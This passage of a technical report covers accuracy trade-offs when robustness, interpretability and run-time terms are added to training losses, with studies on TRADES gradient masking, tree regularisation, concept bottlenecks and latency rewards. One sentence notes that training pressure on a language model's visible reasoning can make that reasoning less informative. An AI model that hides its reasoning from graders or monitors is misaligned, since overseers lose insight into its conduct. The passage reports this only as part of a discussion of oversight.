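| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 |

The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel matched 184 models, 94 of them only approximately because nobody had published a clean accuracy for the exact design. Among the exact matches, the mean gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks also used extra training data, so their gaps may be smaller than robustness alone would produce. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

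The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of that difference comes from architecture, since the best ordinary models use different designs.

Bunzel's study is a preprint, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, every CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy below 64%, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. The study covers 186 published models, none newer than 2024.

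### When a low weight produces a false robustness score

A developer who compares several values of β needs a reliable robustness score for each. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that a low β can make the score itself wrong. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 several times with β = 3, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Two of the runs ended like this (all values in %):

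| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The unstable model scores higher than the regular one on both clean accuracy and PGD-10, so a developer using only those measures would deploy it. But it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues attribute the false score to gradient masking. PGD follows the gradient from the original image towards a higher loss. If the loss surface around the image is very jagged, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to where the loss is high a short distance away. The model then looks robust only because PGD fails to find the alterations that would fool it.

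The robustness term in the TRADES loss compares the model's output on a clean image with its output on the altered image that PGD found. Training can reduce this term by making the outputs steadier, but also by making PGD fail. In one unstable run, Li and colleagues saw accuracy on attacked training images briefly rise above accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, can expose the problem because it needs no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. Because it uses less information than PGD, it should normally reduce accuracy less. If it reduces accuracy more, the gradients are probably misleading. Li and colleagues count a run as unstable when accuracy under PGD-10 is at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack.

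With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate (the length of each training step) of 0.1, this happened in 10 of 10 runs at β = 1, in 7 of 10 at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. Smaller batches and longer steps made it more common. On CIFAR-10, it happened in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at the higher values.

Li and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with a learning rate that falls during training, as is usual in practice. They made three runs for each β, and the averages show how badly such a comparison can go wrong:

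| β | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Unstable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 0 of 3 |
| 6 | 55.7 | 29.4 | 24.4 | 0 of 3 |

The model with β = 1 withstands AutoAttack on fewer than 5% of images. A developer who relied on PGD-10 would conclude that β hardly affects robustness and would choose this model for its clean accuracy.

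This finding means that some of the robust accuracies at low β in the earlier sweep by Zhang and colleagues may be too high, because they tested each β with PGD alone. Unstable runs are rare on CIFAR-10, however, so most of the accuracies are probably sound. They also tested a larger CIFAR-10 network on images altered to fool other models. The network classified at least 70% of those images correctly, more than under direct attack, so the test showed no sign of masking.

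Li and colleagues propose checking, after each pass through the training data, how much more the attack could raise the loss, estimated from the gradient at the attack's final point. If this value is high, the attack has not settled, so the program adds random noise to the images in the next ten batches and does not save that version of the model. With this change, the average accuracy of previously unstable runs under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as that of regular runs.

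Other defenses besides TRADES have also had their robustness overestimated. In *AUTO-ART*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Talluri (2026) reports that the developers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Talluri also cites a later attack that reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models. If that is right, robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is also somewhat too high.

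### Certified training

Testing a model with an attack gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed alteration changes the model's answer for a given input.

One simple method tracks intervals through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2u − 3v, and the attacker can move u anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The program passes this interval to the next layer and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network is certain to give the right answer for all alterations within the limit.

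Certified training puts these worst-case scores into the loss:

L = κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_worst case

The mixing weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Training usually starts near κ = 1, because an untrained network's intervals are too wide to be useful, and lowers κ gradually as ε grows. The intervals also widen from layer to layer and include combinations that no real input can produce, so the network has to become smoother than robustness alone would require. This can reduce accuracy severely. Zhang and colleagues list a 2018 CIFAR-10 network, trained with a related kind of bound, that has 27.07% clean accuracy and 23.54% accuracy under attack.

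A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issues it. According to Talluri, one test suite revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

If the conflict between accuracy and robustness were unavoidable, developers could only choose how much of one to trade for the other. If it results from current data and training methods, better data and methods could improve both.

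In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues used a constructed example to argue that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. One feature agrees with the right answer most of the time, say 95%, and small alterations cannot change it. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the answer, but together they identify it almost perfectly. An attacker can reverse their combined prediction by shifting each of them slightly. A model therefore needs the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy but has to ignore them to be robust, however much training data it has.

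Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubted that the strip example of Zhang and colleagues explains the results on real images. In that example, an attack can move an input to where the right answer is different. On real images, a 3% change in brightness does not change what the image shows, and people classify both versions correctly, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the tradeoff to limited data, and found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew.

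They also showed that correct extra data can make a model worse. Suppose the true rule is y = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂, and there are so few examples that many rules fit. Training picks the rule with the smallest coefficients, which is (0, 0) when there is no information about x₁ and x₂. After adding the correct example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, y = 1, the smallest coefficients that fit are (0.5, 0.5). The first coefficient is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the variance of x₂ in real use is more than three times that of x₁, the average error goes up. Training on altered images can make a network worse in the same way, even when every label is correct.

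Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is robust self-training. The developer trains an ordinary model on labelled images, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust model on both sets. They proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, but for neural networks they showed only that it lowered both clean and robust error on CIFAR-10 compared with plain adversarial training.

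Also in 2020, Yang and colleagues measured distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. The distances were well above twice the usual attack limit ε, so a boundary could in principle separate the classes without coming within ε of any image. They too blamed training methods.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the conflict between accuracy and robustness without ending it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared a network's raw outputs before and after an attack. After adversarial training, the outputs changed less for images on which the attack succeeded than for images on which it failed. They conclude that training enforces stable outputs too strongly on difficult images, and claim that adding a loss term that encourages gradual change improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The measurement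 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since difficult images may lie closer to the decision boundary, where a small change in output is enough to change the prediction.

Wang, Mo and colleagues train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, instead of adding the two losses. They repeatedly average the copies' parameters and restart both copies from the average. They report a milder trade-off than with a joint loss. The developer must still choose a mixing ratio, but for the parameters rather than the losses.

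Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still call the trade-off persistent. They found that 5% of the parameters in a pretrained network received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Updating only about 5% of the parameters matched or exceeded the robustness of full adversarial training on one network and came close on others. Setting the top 5% to zero in a trained network reduced robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these parameters matter for clean accuracy as well as robustness.

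Human vision shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but not that a developer can train one with the available data. For now, it is safer to plan for a loss of clean accuracy and to measure it against an ordinary network of the same architecture trained on the same images.

### Small pixel changes and real disturbances

All of these results depend on which alterations the attacker may use. In SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), a group of German researchers and engineers from companies such as Bosch, Siemens and VW call the usual limits on these alterations "detached" from the requirements of specific applications. They add that the limits mostly ignore how much harm a particular mistake could do. They also suspect that protection against every small alteration is too strong a demand, and suggest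 concentrating on disturbances that are likely to occur and could affect safety. The text dates from 2021, but researchers still train and test with the same limits.

A sticker on a stop sign changes a small part of the image by far more than the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 3%. Thick fog changes almost every pixel by more than the limit. A model can be perfectly robust within the limit and still fail in both cases.

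Robustness to one kind of disturbance also carries over poorly to others. Wang, Mo and colleagues note that training against ℓ∞ attacks typically weakens robustness to ℓ2 attacks. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which the models did worse than random guessing when only the most damaging attack counted. For disturbances such as blur and noise, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites mixed evidence. One study found only a weak link between robustness to artificial and natural disturbances, while a later one found a stronger link when the artificial disturbances were varied enough.

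To cover more than small pixel changes, a developer can replace "any input within ε of x" in the loss with any set of alterations that a program can search, such as stickers of a given size or a range of fog densities. Raghunathan and colleagues, for example, also tested their method on rotated and shifted images. But each new kind of disturbance requires its own search during training and usually its own weight.

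Small pixel changes are still the right test where an attacker can alter the image file, such as a medical scan sent to a diagnostic program. The case for using them is weaker for a roadside camera. A manufacturer that worries about fog and stickers but trains against 3% pixel changes gives up accuracy on unaltered images to protect against a hazard it may not face.

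## Adding interpretability to the loss

A team can measure robustness by counting the test images on which an attack changes the model's prediction. Interpretability has no comparable unit, so any term for it in the loss has to measure a proxy.

Pfau and Jung (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, suggest measuring whether the user and the model agree. The user predicts the answer for a set of test inputs, and E is the average disagreement between those predictions and the model's. Training then minimises L + α·E, where L is the ordinary loss and α is the weight. When both terms use the same loss function, adding E has the same effect as adding the user's predictions to the training data as correct answers. The term therefore pulls the model towards what the user already believes. A model that copied all of a doctor's predictions, including the mistakes, would have an E of zero, although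 the doctor would learn nothing from it.

Every other interpretability term is also a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. Researchers have tried five main kinds.

| What the term scores | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | Number of leaves, rules or features |
| Closeness to a simple model | Complexity of a tree that imitates the network, or the gap between the network and a linear imitation |
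| Use of permitted inputs | How strongly the output depends on inputs that a person has ruled out |
| Human-named intermediate steps | Error in predicting concepts such as "bone spur" |
| Agreement between explanations | Correlation between the importance scores of several explanation methods |

### A price per leaf

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. The simplest interpretability term charges the tree for every leaf:

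score = error + λ × number of leaves

Splitting a leaf in two adds one leaf to the total. With λ = 0.01, the new leaf must remove at least one percentage point of error to pay for itself. Here is an invented tree that sorts pneumonia patients into high and low risk:

| Leaves | Error | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 0.210 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 14.0% | 0.160 | 0.142 |
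| 3 | 11.0% | 0.140 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 0.144 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 10.1% | 0.151 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 9.8% | 0.218 | 0.110 |

At λ = 0.01, the tree with three leaves has the best score, because a fourth leaf removes only 0.6 points of error and adds a full point of penalty. At λ = 0.001, the best tree has five leaves.

This weight is unusually easy to interpret, but it can remove leaves that matter for safety. Among 1,000 patients, λ = 0.01 corresponds to 10 people, so a leaf that corrects the prediction for eight asthmatic patients would disappear, even if those eight were the most likely to die.

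For a linear model, the equivalent is a price per feature. Developers often replace the count with an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. (Such sparsity can also make a model faster.)

### Networks that a small tree can imitate

A penalty on parameters does much less for a deep network, whose individual parameters mean nothing to a reader. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained a small network on a two-dimensional task and found that no strength of L1 penalty made it both simple and accurate. They proposed tree regularisation instead:

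minimise total loss + λ·Ω(θ)

To compute Ω, the program trains a decision tree to reproduce the network's current yes-or-no predictions, then calculates the average number of tests the tree applies to an input. Wu and colleagues chose this average because they wanted a person to be able to work through a prediction by hand. Counting leaves instead would penalise a tree that classifies most inputs quickly and needs a long path only for a few.

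Training a tree gives no gradient, so a second, smaller network learns to estimate Ω from the main network's parameters, using 50 to 100 examples of parameter settings and their true path lengths. The main network trains on this estimate. The estimate is two steps away from human understanding because it estimates the size of a tree that imitates the network.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At average path lengths of 2 to 10 questions, the method gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the usual penalties on parameters did. The trees they show come from networks trained with λ = 2,000. The size of λ is a poor guide to how important interpretability was, because the loss in their formula is a sum over all patients and hours rather than an average.

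A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk, which prompted ideas about what was missing from the data. But that tree agreed with its network on only 81% of test cases, so a doctor who relied on it would be wrong about the network's prediction in roughly one case in five. For the other medical outcomes, agreement ranged from 84% to 93%.

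One tree may also not suit every patient. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the inputs into regions in advance and penalises the complexity of a separate tree for each.

### Training a network together with its linear surrogate

The imitation can also be a linear model, whose coefficients show how much each feature counts. Developers usually fit such a surrogate after the network is finished. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, trained both at once, with the loss

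α·L_prediction + (1 − α)·(f(x) − g(x))²

where f is the network and g the surrogate. At each step, the program first moves g closer to f and then adjusts f to lower the combined loss. The network is under pressure to become easier to imitate.

Charalampakos and colleagues compared fixed values of α with multiple-gradient descent, which recalculates α at every step. Suppose f has two parameters, the gradient of the prediction loss is (2, 0) and the gradient of the surrogate loss is (−1, 1). With α = 0.5, the combined gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the prediction loss but leaves the surrogate loss unchanged. Multiple-gradient descent picks the α that makes the combined gradient shortest. Here α is 0.4 and the combined gradient is (0.2, 0.6), so a small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

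In each cell of the table below, the first number is the network's squared error for POWER and HOUSING (lower is better) or its F1 score for ADULT and MAGIC (higher is better). The F1 score combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. The second number is the mean squared gap between the network and the surrogate (lower is better).

| Dataset | Trained separately | α = 0.5 | α = 0.5, held close to a trained network | α recalculated |
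|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 0.78 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.00001 |
| MAGIC | 0.86 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.86 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.00003 |
| HOUSING | 0.23 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.014 |
| POWER | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.015 | 0.05 / 0.005 | 0.06 / 0.0009 |

Recalculating α gave the smallest gap on every dataset, and predictions at least as good as those with α fixed at 0.5. Charalampakos and colleagues tried nine fixed values on two datasets and found that only values below 0.3 came close to the same gap, but accuracy fell sharply at those values.

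The paper's summary is more favourable than its results. It reports a loss in predictive performance of less than 3% in absolute terms, but F1 on MAGIC drops by 4 points, and the squared error on HOUSING rises by about 17%. The improvement of over 99% in the gap holds for ADULT and MAGIC, but it is about 95% on the other two datasets. Even the 99% is rough, because the reported spread for ADULT is more than 300 times the value itself.

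The fourth column deserves more attention than Charalampakos and colleagues give it. They started from a copy of a fully trained network and added a third term to the loss that kept the copy's predictions close to the original's. They consider this version inferior, but it kept the accuracy of separate training on all four datasets and narrowed the gap considerably. It also used fixed weights, so part of the weakness of the plain weighted sum came from the choice of terms.

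The gaps are smallest on ADULT, where the network and its linear surrogate typically differ by less than 0.01. The surrogate alone should therefore score about 0.77, as the network does, but a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.72. Either a much better linear model exists, in which case a developer could deploy it and discard the network, or the reported figure understates the true gap.

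### Penalising forbidden inputs

A doctor may care less about whether a model is simple than about whether it relies on the right things. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark inputs that should not matter, and penalise the network for using them:

L = cross-entropy + λ₁·Σ (A·G)² + λ₂·Σ θ²

G is the gradient of the model's log-probabilities, summed over the classes, with respect to one input value, such as a pixel. It measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that value. A is 1 if the person has ruled that value out and 0 otherwise. The last term is the usual penalty on large parameters.

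One experiment added a small grey square to a corner of every handwritten digit. The shade identified the digit in training images but was random in test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. When the network was trained not to rely on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained on digits without squares.

λ₁ was 1,000 in most of the experiments, and the reason is instructive. Developers normally choose a weight by trying several values on held-back data. If those data contain the same grey squares as the training data, a network that relies on the squares looks best, and the search would choose λ₁ = 0. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms have similar magnitudes, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data poses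 the same problem. A penalty on the asthma feature would stop the network from treating asthma as protective, but it would not teach the network that asthma is dangerous.

The method needs someone who knows what to rule out and can specify it input by input. This is easy for a column in a patient record but hard for pixels, because the irrelevant object may appear anywhere in the image.

### Concepts with human names

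Radiologists who grade arthritis in a knee look for narrowed joints and bone spurs. A concept bottleneck model first predicts such concepts from the x-ray, then predicts the grade from the concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train both stages with one weighted sum:

L = L_task + λ·(sum of the losses on the individual concepts)

A doctor who sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur can correct that concept, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. This requires someone to label the concepts in the training data.

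On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten concepts, the joint model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, it misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparable, but the joint model made about 14% more mistakes on the birds.

They used λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them. The formula sums the concept losses, so their total weight is 10 × 1 = 10 for knees and 112 × 0.01 = 1.12 for birds. The two settings are therefore closer than the hundredfold difference in λ suggests.

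A low λ makes it easier for the network to encode the grade in its concept probabilities. It might give "bone spur" a probability of 0.71 for one grade and 0.74 for another, so that the second stage can predict the grade from this small difference. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still trains with the same weighted sum and tests for leakage.

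The predicted concepts may also be wrong. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models for chest x-rays predicted concepts with about 75% accuracy when each image had its own concept labels. When all images of a class shared the same labels, accuracy was only 58% to 64%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If a doctor corrects one concept in such a model, the others may still be wrong.

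### Agreement between explanation methods

Many explanation methods give every input feature a score for its influence on the output, and they often disagree. LIME, for example, slightly alters one input many times and fits a simple model to the network's answers, while gradient methods read the influence from the network's own derivatives. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add the agreement between two gradient methods to the loss:

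L = (1 − λ)·L_task − λ·[μ·s + (1 − μ)·p]

Here p is the correlation between the two sets of scores, s is the correlation between their rankings, and μ sets the relative weight of each. The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, so this report uses a minus sign to match the paper's stated aim.

With λ = 0.5 on a housing dataset, the two methods ranked 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement between LIME and another gradient method, neither of which was used in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. On a dataset of electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

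Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect that the agreement term pushes the network towards a linear function. One of their two methods uses the gradient at the input, and the other averages the gradient along a path to it. The two agree perfectly if the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is in a linear model. The term may therefore penalise complexity indirectly.

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and use agreement between explanation methods to choose between trained networks. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, did this while tuning a network's settings, such as its size and training time, on California house prices. They averaged each method's scores over all houses, ranked the eight features, and defined consistency as the mean rank correlation between three methods. One search minimised squared error alone, and a second minimised squared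 error minus consistency, with equal weights.

A third search converted each measure to a desirability between 0 and 1. Error has desirability 1 below 0.1 and 0 above 0.7, while consistency has desirability 1 at a correlation of 1 and 0 at 0.5 or less. The total is the square root of the product of the two desirabilities, so a very low desirability on one measure lowers the total sharply even if the other is high. By this formula, the network from the first search gets about 0.19, and the network from the second gets 0.82.

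| Measure | Error only | Equal weights | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, validation data | 0.524 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Consistency, test data | 0.826 | 1.0 | 0.984 |
| Squared error, validation data | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Squared error, test data | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |

For the network tuned on error alone, latitude strongly raised the price according to two methods and strongly lowered it according to the third. Tuning for consistency removed such contradictions. This seemed to add almost no error on the validation data, which guided the searches, but on the test data the squared error was 35% higher with equal weights and 30% higher with desirability.

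These results don't show that desirability is better than a weighted sum. On the validation data, the network found with desirability also has the lower weighted sum (−0.717, compared with −0.698), so the equal-weights search missed a network that was better by its own measure. The study covers one dataset, and the consistency of the first network rose from 0.524 to 0.826 just because the data changed. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein suggest that consistent models may cope better with unfamiliar data, but they have not tested this yet.

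### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. When data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. An explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If many models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be interpretable.

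There is good evidence that many such models exist. Ross and colleagues made small images that a network could classify either by the corners or by the top row. Networks trained in the ordinary way always learned the corner rule, but adding a penalty for relying on the corners produced an accurate network that used the top row. They also trained a series of networks on ordinary data, each penalised for relying on the inputs that earlier ones had used most, and accuracy mostly stayed high. Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored slightly higher than random forests on the pneumonia data.

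Other comparisons do find that interpretable models are less accurate. On HOUSING, Charalampakos and colleagues measured a squared error of 0.43 for a linear model and 0.23 for a network. The concept model also made more mistakes on birds. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention critics who consider the loss of accuracy too large to accept when the alternative is a foundation model, a very large network pretrained on broad data.

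The two sides are partly measuring different things. A plain linear model represents interpretable models poorly, since the readable pneumonia model used curves and would probably have narrowed the gap on HOUSING too. Test accuracy also overstates how much accuracy interpretability sacrifices when the test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data. In the grey-square experiment, forbidding the shortcut would have appeared to reduce accuracy considerably on such data, but it raised accuracy by about 40 points once the shortcut failed.

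But Rudin's last argument shows only that a readable model is likely to exist, and training still has to find it. "Almost equally accurate" may also not be accurate enough for a safety-critical system, where a rise in error from 1.0% to 1.5% means 50% more mistakes. For tables with meaningful columns, the evidence favours trying a readable model first and using a black box only if it proves better. For images, a developer should expect a readable model to be less accurate, to need more labelling work, or both.

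### Better scores without better understanding

Few researchers check whether their explanations help anyone. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that only 128 (0.7%) included a study with people. A keyword search can miss some of these studies, but not enough to change the conclusion. The two 2025 studies on surrogates and consistency also tested only the proxies.

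People can misread even a very small model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. A short tree can also mislead by what it omits. If two lab values nearly always rise together, a tree trained with a leaf penalty tends to keep only one, and a doctor may conclude that the other is irrelevant to the disease.

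Explanation methods can also agree with one another and still be wrong. The three methods that Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein used compare each input with a baseline of zero, which is the average value of each feature after their rescaling of the data. If a house stands in a district with exactly average income, all three methods therefore give income a score of zero, even if a small change in income would greatly alter the predicted price. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein stress that consistency does not measure correctness.

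Training pressure on a language model's visible reasoning can likewise make that reasoning less informative. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI lists withholding the reasoning from automated graders among its practices.

A team can test understanding directly by planting a shortcut, such as the grey squares, in the training data. It could then show the explanations to half of a group of future users and compare how many people in each half discover what the model relies on. If adding an interpretability term to the loss improves the term's own score but doesn't help anyone find the squares, there is no reason to give it any weight.

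## Adding run-time to the objective

Unlike interpretability, run-time has an accepted unit and can be measured with a clock, but it is still awkward to include in a training objective. Safety depends on the longest run-time rather than the typical one, and the parameters that training adjusts have little effect on run-time.

### Deadlines and worst-case time

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 2 metres in 100 ms. If its obstacle detector takes 100 ms to process each image, the car has moved 2 metres by the time each result arrives. The car relies on that result until the next one arrives 100 ms later, so its information can be up to 200 ms old, during which the car travels 4 metres. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, also note that the delay can reach twice the model's latency.

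A deadline is the latest time at which an answer is still useful, and the system around the model sets it. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes the DIII-D fusion experiment, where computers read sensors, run models and adjust the plasma in fixed cycles. The model that predicts bursts at the plasma's edge runs in a 2 ms cycle. The other stages need most of that time, which leaves the model 0.2 ms.

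A detector with a lower average run-time can still miss more deadlines. Suppose detector P takes 60 ms on every image, while detector Q takes 40 ms on 99 images out of 100 and 400 ms on the other. Q's average is 43.6 ms, so an objective that penalises average run-time ranks Q above P. With a deadline of 100 ms and ten images per second, Q is late about once every ten seconds, and the car travels 8 metres before the late result arrives.

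A model's response may be late because of something outside the model. Chen and colleagues ran a network with 160,000 parameters 1,000 times per second on one processor core. On an idle core, the median response took 0.33 ms. When four other programs competed for the core, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines and its median response took 5.3 seconds. After they gave the network real-time priority, which lets it interrupt the other programs, it missed no deadlines and its slowest response took 0.34 ms. The network and the computer hadn't changed, so a run-time term in the loss couldn't have prevented the missed deadlines.

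Reporting the 99th percentile of run-time instead of the average helps, but it still leaves out the slowest 1% of responses. For a small network that predicts a plasma instability, 99% of responses took at most 16 microseconds (µs) on a processor core and 97 µs on an A100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU). The slowest responses took 120 µs on the core and 133 µs on the GPU, so the core's sixfold advantage almost disappeared.

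Measuring the worst-case run-time is even harder. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) look for the fastest rate at which a network always finishes on time. They raise the rate until a run finishes late, then confirm a candidate rate with three batches of 1,000 runs. If all 3,000 runs finish on time, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 will be late. For a camera recording 30 images per second, that could still mean a late result about every 33 seconds.

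Engineers can instead predict an upper limit on run-time from the program and the hardware. According to *DARIS* (2025), a paper on scheduling neural networks on GPUs, such methods often reduce the number of inputs the system can process or give overly pessimistic estimates. A pessimistic estimate is safe, but it may lead a team to reject a network that would have met the deadline.

### Finding a substitute for the missing gradient

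Changing a parameter from 0.31 to 0.32 may change a network's output, but the processor performs the same multiplication in almost the same time. The gradient of run-time with respect to the parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere. Run-time changes in jumps, when a layer is removed or a filter becomes smaller.

A lookup table can turn these jumps into a smooth quantity. The developer measures each type of layer once on the target hardware. Suppose a layer with small filters takes 2.0 ms and one with large filters takes 3.1 ms. During training, the network chooses the small filters with probability p, so the expected time is

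2.0·p + 3.1·(1 − p)

Raising p, the probability of a layer's faster option, by 0.1 lowers the layer's expected time by 0.11 ms, so training can adjust p to reduce run-time. The developer adds up the expected times of all layers, multiplies the total by a weight and adds the result to the loss. When training ends, each layer keeps its most probable option.

Adding up separately measured layer times gives only an estimate of run-time, because layers interact on real hardware. Chen and colleagues explain that in a small network, copying data and starting each operation on a GPU can take longer than the arithmetic. The sum may count some of these delays twice and miss others.

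Another method penalises the number of active parameters. Each filter gets a gate between 0 and 1, and the loss includes a weight multiplied by the sum of the gates. Training closes the gates of filters that contribute little, and the developer then deletes those filters, which makes the remaining matrices smaller. Setting scattered parameters to zero usually saves no time on ordinary hardware, because the hardware still multiplies by the zeros.

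Ranking networks by parameter count can also put their run-times in the wrong order. On the A100, the network with 160,000 parameters took 216 µs, while one with 745,000 took 90 µs. The smaller network consists of about a hundred small operations that run almost one after another, so most of the GPU is idle.

Counting arithmetic operations isn't much better. *MnasNet* (2018), a Google paper on designing networks for phones, compares two image classifiers that need 575 million and 564 million operations per image. On the same phone, the first took 113 ms and the second 183 ms.

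### The MnasNet reward

*MnasNet* avoids proxies by measuring every candidate on the device. A controller network proposes an architecture, a training program trains it briefly to estimate its accuracy, and a phone measures its run-time. The controller then learns from a reward, which it tries to make as large as possible:

reward = accuracy × (latency / T)^w

T is the target latency. The exponent w can differ between networks that meet the target and those that miss it. The "soft" version uses −0.07 for both. The "hard" version uses 0 for networks that meet the target and −1 for those that miss it.

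The Google team observed that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. They chose w = −0.07 so that two networks that differed in this way would receive the same reward. This requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, so w = −ln 1.05 / ln 2 ≈ −0.07.

The paper multiplies accuracy and latency instead of adding them because a product is easy to customise, and it describes a weighted sum as likely to work too. In a sum, an extra 20 ms lowers the reward by the same amount whether the network takes 20 ms or 120 ms, whereas in the product, doubling the latency always lowers the reward by about 5%, whether the developer measures time in seconds or milliseconds. Taking logarithms turns the product into log(accuracy) + w·log(latency/T), which is a weighted sum of transformed objectives.

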